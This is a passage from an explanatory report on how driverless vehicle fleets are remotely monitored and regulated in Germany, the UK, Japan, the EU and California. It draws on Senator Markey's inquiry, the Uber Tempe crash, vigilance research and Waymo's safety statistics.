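A 2022 implementing ordinance adds duties for the vehicle's keeper, usually the operator. Its original version requires a full inspection every 90 days and an extended check each day before the vehicle goes into service, including the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need about 33 full inspections a day. The ordinance also calls for Technical Supervision to have an engineering degree or a technician's certificate in a relevant field. That is reasonable for judging a brake fault, but a lot to ask for confirming that an object in the road is an empty bag.

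The keeper must store data about interventions by Technical Supervision, crashes, near misses and malfunctions. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data, which include the software status and the delay in the data link. The authority does not receive the data routinely, so its officials have to know when to request them.

### Licensed operators in Britain and Japan

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives a similar job to a company, the licensed operator. On journeys with no user in charge, meaning nobody on board has to be ready to drive, the operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, which would include a flat tyre or a passenger falling ill. Another company, usually the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a fault goes unnoticed, investigators may have to work out whether the developer's checks or the operator's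 staff should have found it.

The Act leaves most of the operator's duties to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. Until ministers write these regulations, it is unclear whether an operator must employ people to watch telemetry or how quickly they must respond. The Act is clearer that a company can commit an offence by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding information they need. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

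Japan has allowed "specified automated operation" since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the local public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or works at remote monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor must make sure this equipment is working and end the automated trip at once if it isn't, even when the vehicle itself is sound. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the fire service and send staff to the scene.

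### European and global rules for approving vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of automated driving systems in much more detail than fleet operation. The manufacturer decides in its safety concept whether the system needs a remote person, who may assist the vehicle but not drive it. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may set off again only once its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Aurora follows a similar principle in Texas by asking a specialist to approve a restart.

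The regulation also requires manufacturers to report certain occurrences to the approval authority, including failures to reach a minimal risk condition, communication problems, and interactions with remote operators that relate to major failures. This requirement would not cover a lidar that merely needs cleaning, but it is closer to fault reporting than a rule that covers only crashes.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, similarly requires manufacturers to present a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report on them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations, countries have six months to object, so the new rules could not bind anyone before the end of 2026. The rules leave liability and the licensing of operators to national law, so a manufacturer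 could obtain one approval for several countries and still have to organise its remote staff differently in each.

### California's communication link

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and those on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

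California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to test without a driver to certify that each vehicle has a communication link for its location and status. It also requires a "system and process" that continuously monitors the vehicle's status and functionality, and the link itself, over a redundant network. The company must describe which data it monitors, what happens if the link fails, and what its staff do after a hardware or software failure.

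The new text requires continuous monitoring without saying that a person has to do it. An earlier version, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt*, defined a remote operator as somebody who "engages and monitors the autonomous vehicle". The 2026 definition of a remote assistant omits monitoring and describes a person who gives a vehicle advice or new goals, or alerts the ADS that it needs to enter a minimal risk condition. Waymo's assistants, who answer questions and don't watch cars, fit this definition better than the old one. The change is sensible for large fleets, since software can track thousands of tyre pressures and a person can't. However, a company can now meet the definition without making any particular person responsible for reading a warning.

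Remote assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirement to commercial services. In the replies to Senator Markey a few weeks earlier, Motional was the only company without remote driving that clearly described being able to stop a car. The others may have had the function without mentioning it or had to add it.

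The rules set deadlines for emergencies. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. These limits respond to incidents like the San Francisco blackout, when the city once waited almost an hour for Waymo. The DMV's summary includes no deadline for reading a fault report.

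Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car was dangerous. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says officers can start issuing notices on 1 July 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives 1 January, which is less plausible because the DMV adopted the rules in April.

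### Duties and liability compared

| | Who monitors | What remote staff can order | Required speed of response | Who pays for damage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A qualified person, but not constantly | Switching off; approved manoeuvres | Immediately, with no number | The keeper or its insurer |
| UK | A licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The vehicle's insurer |
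| Japan | A supervisor on board or at monitoring equipment | End of the automated trip | At once after a crash or loss of monitoring | Whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit |
| EU approval rules | Depends on the manufacturer's safety concept | Assistance, but no driving | No general limit | Decided by national law |
| California | The company, by a "system and process" | Immobilisation, a controlled stop, advice | 30 seconds for emergency officials | Decided by general liability law |

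Victims can recover money comparatively easily in Germany, where the vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of a mistake. The keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million, double the usual limit. In the UK, the insurer compensates the victim of an automated vehicle and can then try to recover the money from the company at fault. In California, a manufacturer must show that it can pay a judgment, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, but the victim may still have to prove who was responsible.

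Fault data can determine who is to blame for a failure. If a car sent three warnings about its brakes and the operator kept it in service, the operator will probably carry more of the blame than the brake supplier. If the car sent no warnings, the checks come under scrutiny. Good records can therefore protect a company or be used against it, which is one argument for rules like Germany's that specify what it must store.

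### What reaches the regulators

In the United States, the main source of national data is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report a crash if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They must report serious crashes within five days and send less serious ones in monthly batches. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes in the twelve months before June 2026. Since 2021, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, most of them minor, and two with deaths.

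The order leaves out most of what an operations centre deals with, such as help requests, missed heartbeats and cars that stop in a junction without hitting anything. The 1,500 or more stalls during the blackout were not crashes, so a researcher who relied on reports filed under the order might not notice that the evening was unusual. A fault can also reach NHTSA through a recall, but that can take weeks, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

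In October 2021, a diagnostic function in a Pony.ai test vehicle in California misread a harmless rounding difference as evidence that the car had lost track of its position. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds, hitting a road divider and a traffic sign. The company corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. On a straight, empty road, the same false fault might have stayed hidden as an entry in the company's own logs.

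California now collects some of what the federal order omits. The DMV has dropped its disengagement reports, which counted how often the automation was switched off or disengaged itself, and instead requires data on mileage, system failures and immobilisations. An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on site or remotely. The company must report how long the vehicle was stopped, what staff tried before moving it manually, whether it obstructed emergency services and whether other vehicles of the same company stopped at the same time. Data on simultaneous stops should make common-cause failures much easier to find.

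The definition still excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off after advice from a remote assistant. Many of the blackout stalls probably ended this way, though at least 63 needed manual retrieval. The system-failure reports, as the California State Assembly describes them, cover failures in which a test driver took over, so they would leave out driverless cars, which have no test driver.

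| Event | Report to the operator | NHTSA's crash order | California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak lidar; the car finishes its trip and returns to the depot | Fault report | No | Apparently not |
| The car waits in a lane, then continues after remote advice | Help request | No | No |
| The car breaks down in a lane and a crew collects it | Fault report | No | Yes, as an immobilisation |
| A remote driver steers the car into a fence | Collision alert | Yes, if it meets the damage threshold | Yes |

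Companies must also report hard braking, but only for vehicles with a testing permit. The requirement applies on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), when a car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. These reports could reveal perception software that detects obstacles that aren't there, a problem the car would not report as a fault.

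All these reports depend on what the company knows and is willing to say. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the October 2023 crash but paused it before the car dragged a pedestrian. Until this year, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit as a sanction. It can now restrict a fleet's size, hours, speed or area, so officials can respond to a poor report without closing the service. A company can also miss an event by accident. Senator Markey's office has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's automated telemetry, which feeds the published safety figures for its driver-assistance system, omits crashes that damage the car's communication equipment or happen without a connection.

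### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions seeking information that no regulator publishes. He asked how often vehicles call on remote staff and how often the staff's answer changes the vehicle's plan. He also asked about the staff's location, licences, training and working hours, and about connection delays, security, record-keeping, internal rules and every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. He did not ask how many faults the vehicles report or who handles them.

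The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March. They described their training and security at length, but none said how often its vehicles received remote assistance. Interiano, replying for Aurora, wrote only that the frequency "varies". Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers. Motional described how the mix of requests had changed but gave no total. Zoox pointed to its crash reports, and it doesn't ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions in them secret.

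Several companies gave commercial reasons for withholding information. Waymo argued that the figures would show competitors how fast its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. Nuro added that a detailed public answer could weaken security and privacy. Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss some of the withheld information in a protected setting, so they objected more to publication than to oversight.

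Secrecy has some justification, because a rival could learn where Waymo's software struggles from figures broken down by city and type of request. But a single yearly figure for the whole fleet would reveal much less. Waymo also listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential in a letter that included both numbers needed to calculate it.

May Mobility wrote that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that companies have no standard way of counting, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo considers the raw number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. Raw numbers could also make a company whose cars request help early, as a precaution, look worse than one whose cars continue despite uncertainty.

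The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (31 March 2026) argued that the public can't judge the companies' claims about autonomy without knowing how much their cars rely on people. It was most critical of Tesla, because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely. It also questioned the assurance that an automated driving system will ignore bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board had found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

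That incident is a strong counterexample to an absolute promise, though it doesn't show how often cars follow bad advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a query it sent because its software was uncertain.

The comparability argument supports defining the numbers before publishing them, but it is a weak reason to publish none. A regulator could ask companies to report how many requests their cars sent, how many a person answered, and how many answers changed the vehicle's plan, each per 1,000 miles. The second and third figures would address Waymo's objection about questions its cars settle themselves. Officials would still have to consider the figures alongside crashes and stalls, because a company could reduce its requests by making its cars less cautious.

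The inquiry obtained some figures for communication delays. After follow-up questions, May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox gave 333. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds one way, and Motional reported 300 from vehicle to staff and 80 from staff to vehicle. The senator's office considered the variation a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

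Markey (2026) then urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations. The safety case that California now requires must cover some of the information he wanted, namely response times and the average and maximum delay between a vehicle and its remote assistant. A company may therefore have to give the DMV information that it refuses to make public.

### Ten measures from MITRE

Common definitions could start from the ten measures that Rudin and colleagues propose for operations centres. Four concern vehicles on the road: the response time to a stopped vehicle, and the numbers of recoveries, forced minimal risk manoeuvres and collisions that involve remote assistance. Others cover disruptions to emergency responders, repeated incidents, and how long the centre and the fleet are out of service. The rest measure how quickly the operator implements avoidance areas, where the fleet must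 not go, and how often vehicles violate them.

Rudin and colleagues designed these measures to help companies assess their own centres, so a regulator would have to tighten them for public use. In the hypothetical blackout with 1,000 vehicles, a company could report a response time of 189 seconds or 30 seconds for the same service, depending on whether it starts timing when the vehicle sends a request or when an assistant opens it. Averages would also hide nights when responses were slow, so companies should publish the response times for the slowest 1% of requests as well.

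Comparing counts also requires a common base, such as forced stops per million miles. A fleet with 40 forced stops in a million miles has a better record than one with 20 in 200,000 miles, which is a rate of 100 per million.

None of the ten measures counts faults directly. It would help to also measure how long a person takes to acknowledge a serious fault report, and how many defects technicians find during inspections that the vehicle had not reported. The defect count would give outsiders a rough check on diagnostic coverage, although a company that inspects its cars carelessly would find fewer defects, which would make its coverage look better.

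### The TÜV SÜD audit of Waymo

Independent auditors can examine confidential material without publishing it. In 2025, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, the auditors spent several days at one of its facilities, observed training and daily work, and assessed whether staff followed the safety procedures. They also checked that staff were providing remote assistance and not driving the vehicles remotely, and they reviewed cybersecurity. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow the AVSC's guidance on remote assistance. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

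The audit is better evidence than a company's description of itself, because outsiders watched the work. But the guidance comes from an industry consortium, and the public account of the audit comes largely from Waymo. Following the guidance shows that a company trains and supervises its staff in a recognised way, not how often they give wrong answers. Waymo's summary contains no error rates, request counts or response times.

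Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. The audit's summary mentions no test of how the centres would cope with a sudden surge in requests, the weakness that the blackout exposed. The audit covered the people who respond to requests from cars, but its stated scope did not include whether anyone at Waymo reads a report about a weak lidar in time.

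## Whether remote reporting can replace a person on board

An audit can show that remote staff follow their procedures, but not that those procedures achieve as much as a person in the vehicle would. Whether they do varies by task. It also depends on that person's role, because a driver who steers all day notices different things from a safety driver who watches software steer.

| Task | Who does it in a driverless fleet | What remains undone |
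|---|---|---|
| Noticing smells, noises and vibrations | Sensors, for some of them; passengers who call; technicians at the next inspection | A smell in an empty vehicle |
| Judging severity | The vehicle, by fixed rules; sometimes remote staff | Circumstances that the rules don't cover |
| Acting within seconds | The vehicle | Any response to a fault it has not detected |
| Helping passengers | Remote staff, by voice; ambulance or field crews | Anything that needs hands, until somebody arrives |
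| Dealing with police and bystanders | Remote staff, then a field crew | Gestures that the vehicle doesn't recognise |
| Answering for the vehicle | The company | A responsible person at the scene |

### Smells, noises and vibrations

Sensors can replace some of what a driver hears and feels. An accelerometer can pick up the shaking of a damaged wheel, and a microphone can record a scraping noise. Zoox's remote staff can hear sound from the robotaxi's microphones, according to the company's reply to Senator Markey, but they connect only after the robotaxi requests help. A temperature sensor can detect a hot brake if an engineer anticipated that failure and installed the sensor, while a driver can also smell failures that nobody anticipated.

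Passengers can fill part of this gap. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes how Sarah Vasile, a frequent Waymo passenger in Los Angeles, realised just before a ride that she had stepped in dog mess. She pressed the car's call button, and staff told her that the car would return to its depot after her trip. A passenger who smells burning can press the same button. In an empty robotaxi or a driverless truck, nobody is there to press it, so a brake that starts to drag after the morning inspection may go unnoticed until the vehicle returns, unless a sensor detects it.

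Drivers also miss or ignore defects. Almost all the crashes that NHTSA attributes to faulty equipment must involve vehicles with a driver on board. A robotaxi that measures its tyre pressures all day will find a slow puncture sooner than a driver who checks the tyres twice a year. Sensors are therefore probably better at finding common defects that are easy to measure, and people at finding unusual ones.

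### Faults that the vehicle does not detect

Remote staff who act only on request don't learn of a fault unless the vehicle detects it or a passenger or bystander calls them. Waymo's assistants don't monitor cars. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests, and the company told the senator that they "do not connect to vehicles at will". Internal software assigns each connection, so an operator who suspects a problem with a particular car apparently has no way to look at it.

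For the robotaxi with the weak roof lidar, this leaves three possibilities. If the car detects the problem and grades it correctly, it slows down or returns to the depot, and staff mainly have to arrange the repair. If it detects the problem but grades it wrongly, staff can correct the mistake if they get enough data to notice it. If it detects nothing, it sends no report and keeps carrying passengers. Remote staff therefore add the most safety in the second case. In the third, they are limited by what the car's diagnostics can detect, unless somebody also looks for patterns in the telemetry.

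The operators reply that the vehicle doesn't need remote staff to be safe. Interiano wrote that Aurora's safety requirements call for a truck to stay safe even if a specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason". Tesla said it designed its system to drive safely in common and uncommon situations without remote assistance. Waymo said its cars avoid collisions in real time on their own and that help requests aren't meant for this.

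This is a sound design principle, and it addresses the fear that a dropped call could cause a crash. But it doesn't deal with undetected faults. If the vehicle has to be safe alone, its safety depends entirely on its own checks, and there is no other safeguard on the road against a defect they miss.

Outsiders would need several kinds of evidence to check the claim. One is the record of miles driven without a connection. If no crash happens in a given number of miles, the true crash rate is, with about 95% confidence, below:

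Upper limit of the crash rate ≈ 3 / miles driven

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page comparing the company's crashes with those of human drivers, gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If the cars drove about 800,000 miles without a connection and had no injury crashes, that would be enough to show that they do better than that rate. The human rate for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so the cars would need about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, but presumably only a small part of that is without a connection, and those miles may be in places that aren't typical of the city.

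Such a record would mostly describe cars without defects. To learn about defective ones, an independent tester would have to damage sensors on purpose, with the link switched off, and record when the vehicle detected the fault and what it did. Cutting a lidar's data completely, as Aurora did in Texas, is the easy version of this test. A better test would reduce the lidar's range by a few per cent at a time, or feed the computer plausible but wrong distances. Technicians' records of defects that the vehicles had failed to report would show how often such failures happen in normal service.

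### Judging how serious a fault is

A vehicle applies its severity grades consistently, while a driver who is late for a delivery may be tempted to ignore a warning. But a driver can also use knowledge that isn't in the rules. The driver may know, for example, that the next exit leads to a garage or that the noise started after a deep pothole.

Remote staff could bring back some of this judgement. Tesla says its operators are trained on the car's vital data, and Aurora's specialists have to approve a restart after some faults. But remote staff can't feel whether a wheel is hot, and most of what they know comes from the equipment they are supposed to judge. A driver who doubts a warning lamp can get out and look, while a remote specialist can ask for a camera image, if a camera points the right way, or send a field crew and wait.

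For many faults, this disadvantage causes delay but does not reduce safety, because staff can keep the vehicle parked until a technician has seen it. It matters more if the vehicle has stopped where both waiting and moving on are risky.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

When a fault or a driving error becomes dangerous within seconds, only the vehicle or somebody inside it can respond. But a person on board may be of little help. For example, on the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

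The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber also had not programmed it to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did.

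The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. After that second, it was too late to avoid the crash, and the design didn't allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. No remote assistant could have understood the scene and responded in that time.

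The operator was trained, had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had no reprimands and had received a performance award. Yet she spent nearly a third of this trip looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

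Uber's management made this more likely. Five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its test cars, and supervisors rarely watched the camera footage of the remaining one. In the few videos they watched between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule on phones. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that raised an alert if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

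An automatic backup might have done better than the operator. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

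The NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor in the crash, so the crash is evidence about supervising software and only indirectly about broken parts. It still suggests that having a person in the seat is not enough to catch what the software misses.

### How attention declines

Experiments suggest that the operator in Tempe was an extreme case of a common problem. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people ride in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards that the automation might miss. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), they report that detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. By the end, participants detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Participants also found the task stressful, which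 suggests that they had not simply stopped trying.

Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that a follow-up experiment found a decline of up to 21% after 40 minutes. Much of that decline may come early. *Underload on the Road* reviews vigilance research going back to experiments with radar operators in the 1940s, and finds that performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. Replacing a safety driver every two hours would therefore do little to prevent the decline.

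Simulators may exaggerate the problem, because nobody can get hurt in one. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025) studied eight people who supervised automated shuttles on board and found that they were generally alert enough. They reported serious sleepiness in only 1% of their shifts, although 27% of shifts followed a night with less than six hours of sleep. But they paid less attention to their surroundings than the researchers expected. Eight people are too few to support strong conclusions about operators in general.

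People have also stopped paying attention during companies' own test drives. According to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), volunteers in Google's early self-driving cars became distracted or tired despite being told to pay attention. The project, which later became Waymo, concluded that a car needing no human intervention would be safer. According to Electrek (2025), a passenger in San Francisco wrote in November 2025 that the safety driver of a Tesla robotaxi had fallen asleep at least three times during one ride, and that the car's warning sound woke him each time.

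All of this research concerns people who supervise automation. An ordinary driver has to keep looking at the road to stay in the lane, and feels a soft tyre through the steering wheel. The research is therefore a strong argument against relying on a safety driver, but a weaker one against relying on the ordinary driver whom a robotaxi replaces.

Remote staff also have limited attention. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested three ways of remotely guiding automated vehicles through roadworks, with one to four requests at a time. Operators attended to each vehicle less promptly when they had more vehicles to help, and with four vehicles some coped much better than others. Drawing a path for the vehicle seemed to work better than the other two methods when operators had several vehicles to help, so better tools can offset part of the decline.

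A person who monitors a whole fleet also has the advantage of seeing faults more often than a safety driver does. In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles, with one relevant fault per 100,000 vehicle-hours, a safety driver who spent 2,000 hours a year in one vehicle would meet such a fault about once in 50 years. If every vehicle were on the road and detected all its relevant faults, a person monitoring the whole fleet would see one about every four eight-hour shifts. This is often enough to stay in practice, although the monitor would still have to distinguish real faults from false alarms.

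### Sleeping passengers in Austin

Remote staff can sometimes see exactly what is wrong but be unable to fix it. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car in Los Angeles on the way home from a party. A taxi driver would have shaken him by the shoulder, but the remote assistant had to use the loudspeakers. Transport Topics reports that the assistant repeatedly tried to wake him and then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

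In Austin, the emergency services recorded 99 such calls during Waymo's first nine months there, or 11 a month. Dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about three of the 99 calls ended with someone going to hospital. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, told the city council in April 2026 that these calls use a lot of resources. Officials at an Austin public meeting put the number in San Francisco at 250 for 2025, though San Francisco has not released a figure.

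In these cases, detection, the data link and the human response all worked. The car had a camera, the assistant looked at the picture and spoke to the passenger, and the procedure led to the right phone number. But nobody was within reach of the passenger, so the city sent someone. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who analysed the San Francisco blackout, argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving by doing this work, and that this weakens the companies' incentive to solve the problem themselves.

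Waymo says its cars may handle emergencies better than a taxi does. David Margines, a director of product management at the company, points out that a taxi driver may not know how to respond. In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital gave birth in a Waymo car in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called her and contacted 911. A driver might assume that a silent, seriously ill passenger is drunk and leave them alone, so the roughly three people in Austin who needed a hospital may have benefited from the cautious procedure.

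The number of calls alone can't settle this, because nobody has published how often taxi drivers call an ambulance for a sleeping passenger. Still, 11 calls a month in one city is few enough for the company to send its own field staff to most of them. A slower crew could be fatal, though, for the rare passenger who is having a heart attack. A cabin sensor that measured breathing reliably would let assistants send an ambulance to that passenger and a colleague to the others.

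Some of a driver's tasks are even simpler, such as closing a door that passengers left open. Operators of driverless cars pay nearby gig workers to do this.

### Police officers, firefighters and bystanders

A driver who comes upon an accident can lower the window and ask a police officer where to go. When a Waymo car comes upon one, the company's Event Response Team has to talk to the police remotely. This works when the conversation can wait a minute, but less well when a firefighter wants the car to move immediately.

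Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, wants all companies to use the same method for immobilising a vehicle, opening its doors and contacting remote staff. His crews have about four minutes to get to an emergency and no time to look up which company's vehicle is in the way. They don't need instructions to deal with a human driver. A common standard would be a small burden on the companies compared with the delays it could prevent, but it would not help when a vehicle fails to recognise an emergency.

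In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the companies that some automated vehicles were driving through emergency scenes, failing to respond to flares and traffic cones, and obstructing ambulances. Misreading such a scene doesn't trigger a request for help, just as an undetected lidar fault doesn't trigger a report. Remote staff then learn of the problem when someone calls to complain. A person on board would usually understand a firefighter's wave, although human drivers also block ambulances.

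### Who answers for a mistake

It is not always right to hold the driver responsible for a crash, even though the driver is the obvious choice. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. The board still voted 3–0 for a probable cause that named the operator first, and prosecutors in Arizona had already said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

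If a car has no driver, the company can't shift the blame to one. That is an improvement if it makes managers spend more on sensors and inspections. But a company can't lose a driving licence or be injured in a crash. A driver who hears a grinding noise has a personal reason to stop, whereas the employees who set the threshold for a brake warning may never meet anyone who rides in the car.

Remote staff could become the new people to blame. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training before the agent can return to live work. This protects passengers from a repeated error, but agents who fear for their jobs may be slower to admit a mistake. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns, which is more likely to reveal problems. Neither policy makes clear who would be responsible if nobody read a fault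 report.

### What Waymo's safety record measures

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo claimed that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. Waymo now reports 95% fewer such crashes, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction for suspected serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier peer-reviewed study by the same group, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1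 million miles. The advantage has therefore lasted while the mileage grew about eightfold.

The serious-injury figure is based on few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if luck kept the number low and the long-term average for this distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Waymo employees did much of the research, but they used crash reports that NHTSA publishes, which others can check.

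Insurance claims support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so newer equipment alone explains little of the difference.

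This is strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole causes fewer injuries than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. But the evidence doesn't show whether remote reporting halved the number of serious crashes or prevented none, because the record reflects the combined effect of the software, sensors, inspections, remote staff and the choice of where and when to drive. Suppose fault reports to the operations centre prevented three serious crashes. Without them, there would have been six instead of three, and the reduction would have been 90% instead of 95%, which is still excellent.

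Waymo counts two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 for human drivers. A failed brake or burst tyre could easily cause this type of crash, so the low number suggests that undetected mechanical faults seldom hurt anyone. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 compared with 169. Some of the 88 could involve cars that stopped because of a fault and were hit from behind, but the summary doesn't count them separately.

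The comparison also leaves out some of the harm a stranded vehicle can do. It covers surface streets but not freeways, where stopping in a lane is most dangerous. It counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it would miss a collision between two other cars swerving around a stalled Waymo. It also doesn't count an ambulance getting stuck behind a robotaxi, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

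To isolate the effect of remote reporting, a company would have to publish how often staff took a vehicle out of service because of a fault report, and how many of those vehicles had a dangerous defect. It could also compare cities or periods with different monitoring, if the software and roads were the same.

### Koopman, Cummings and the companies

Koopman doesn't expect software to anticipate everything that can happen on a road. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports his view that people will play a role in how these vehicles behave, and therefore in safety, "for the foreseeable future". If so, remote staff affect safety and aren't just customer service, so companies have to take as much care in designing, testing and staffing the operations centre as they take with the brakes.

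Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised NHTSA, told Reuters after the San Francisco blackout that remote operations exist so that people can step in when the system fails to respond properly. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports. Her description of their purpose conflicts with a design in which staff wait for a vehicle to request help, because a system that responds wrongly may also fail to make the request.

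According to Futurism, she also told Wired that companies keep their assistance rates private because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Waymo's reply to this kind of criticism is that its cars ask for extra context even when they could confidently proceed, so a high rate could be a sign of caution. Both explanations are consistent with companies withholding the rates, and neither side can prove its case until the rates are published. Waymo's injury record makes it hard to believe that its cars are incapable of driving, but it doesn't show how often they would get stuck without help.

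Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides define "safe without remote help" differently. The companies mean that a vehicle without help won't hit anything and will stop if it has to. The critics also consider the effects around the vehicle after it stops, and the effects of hundreds stopping at once. A car that waits at a dark junction for an answer can meet the companies' definition while blocking a fire engine. After the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, the wider definition is more useful for a city, although the narrower one matters more to a passenger travelling at 60 km/h.

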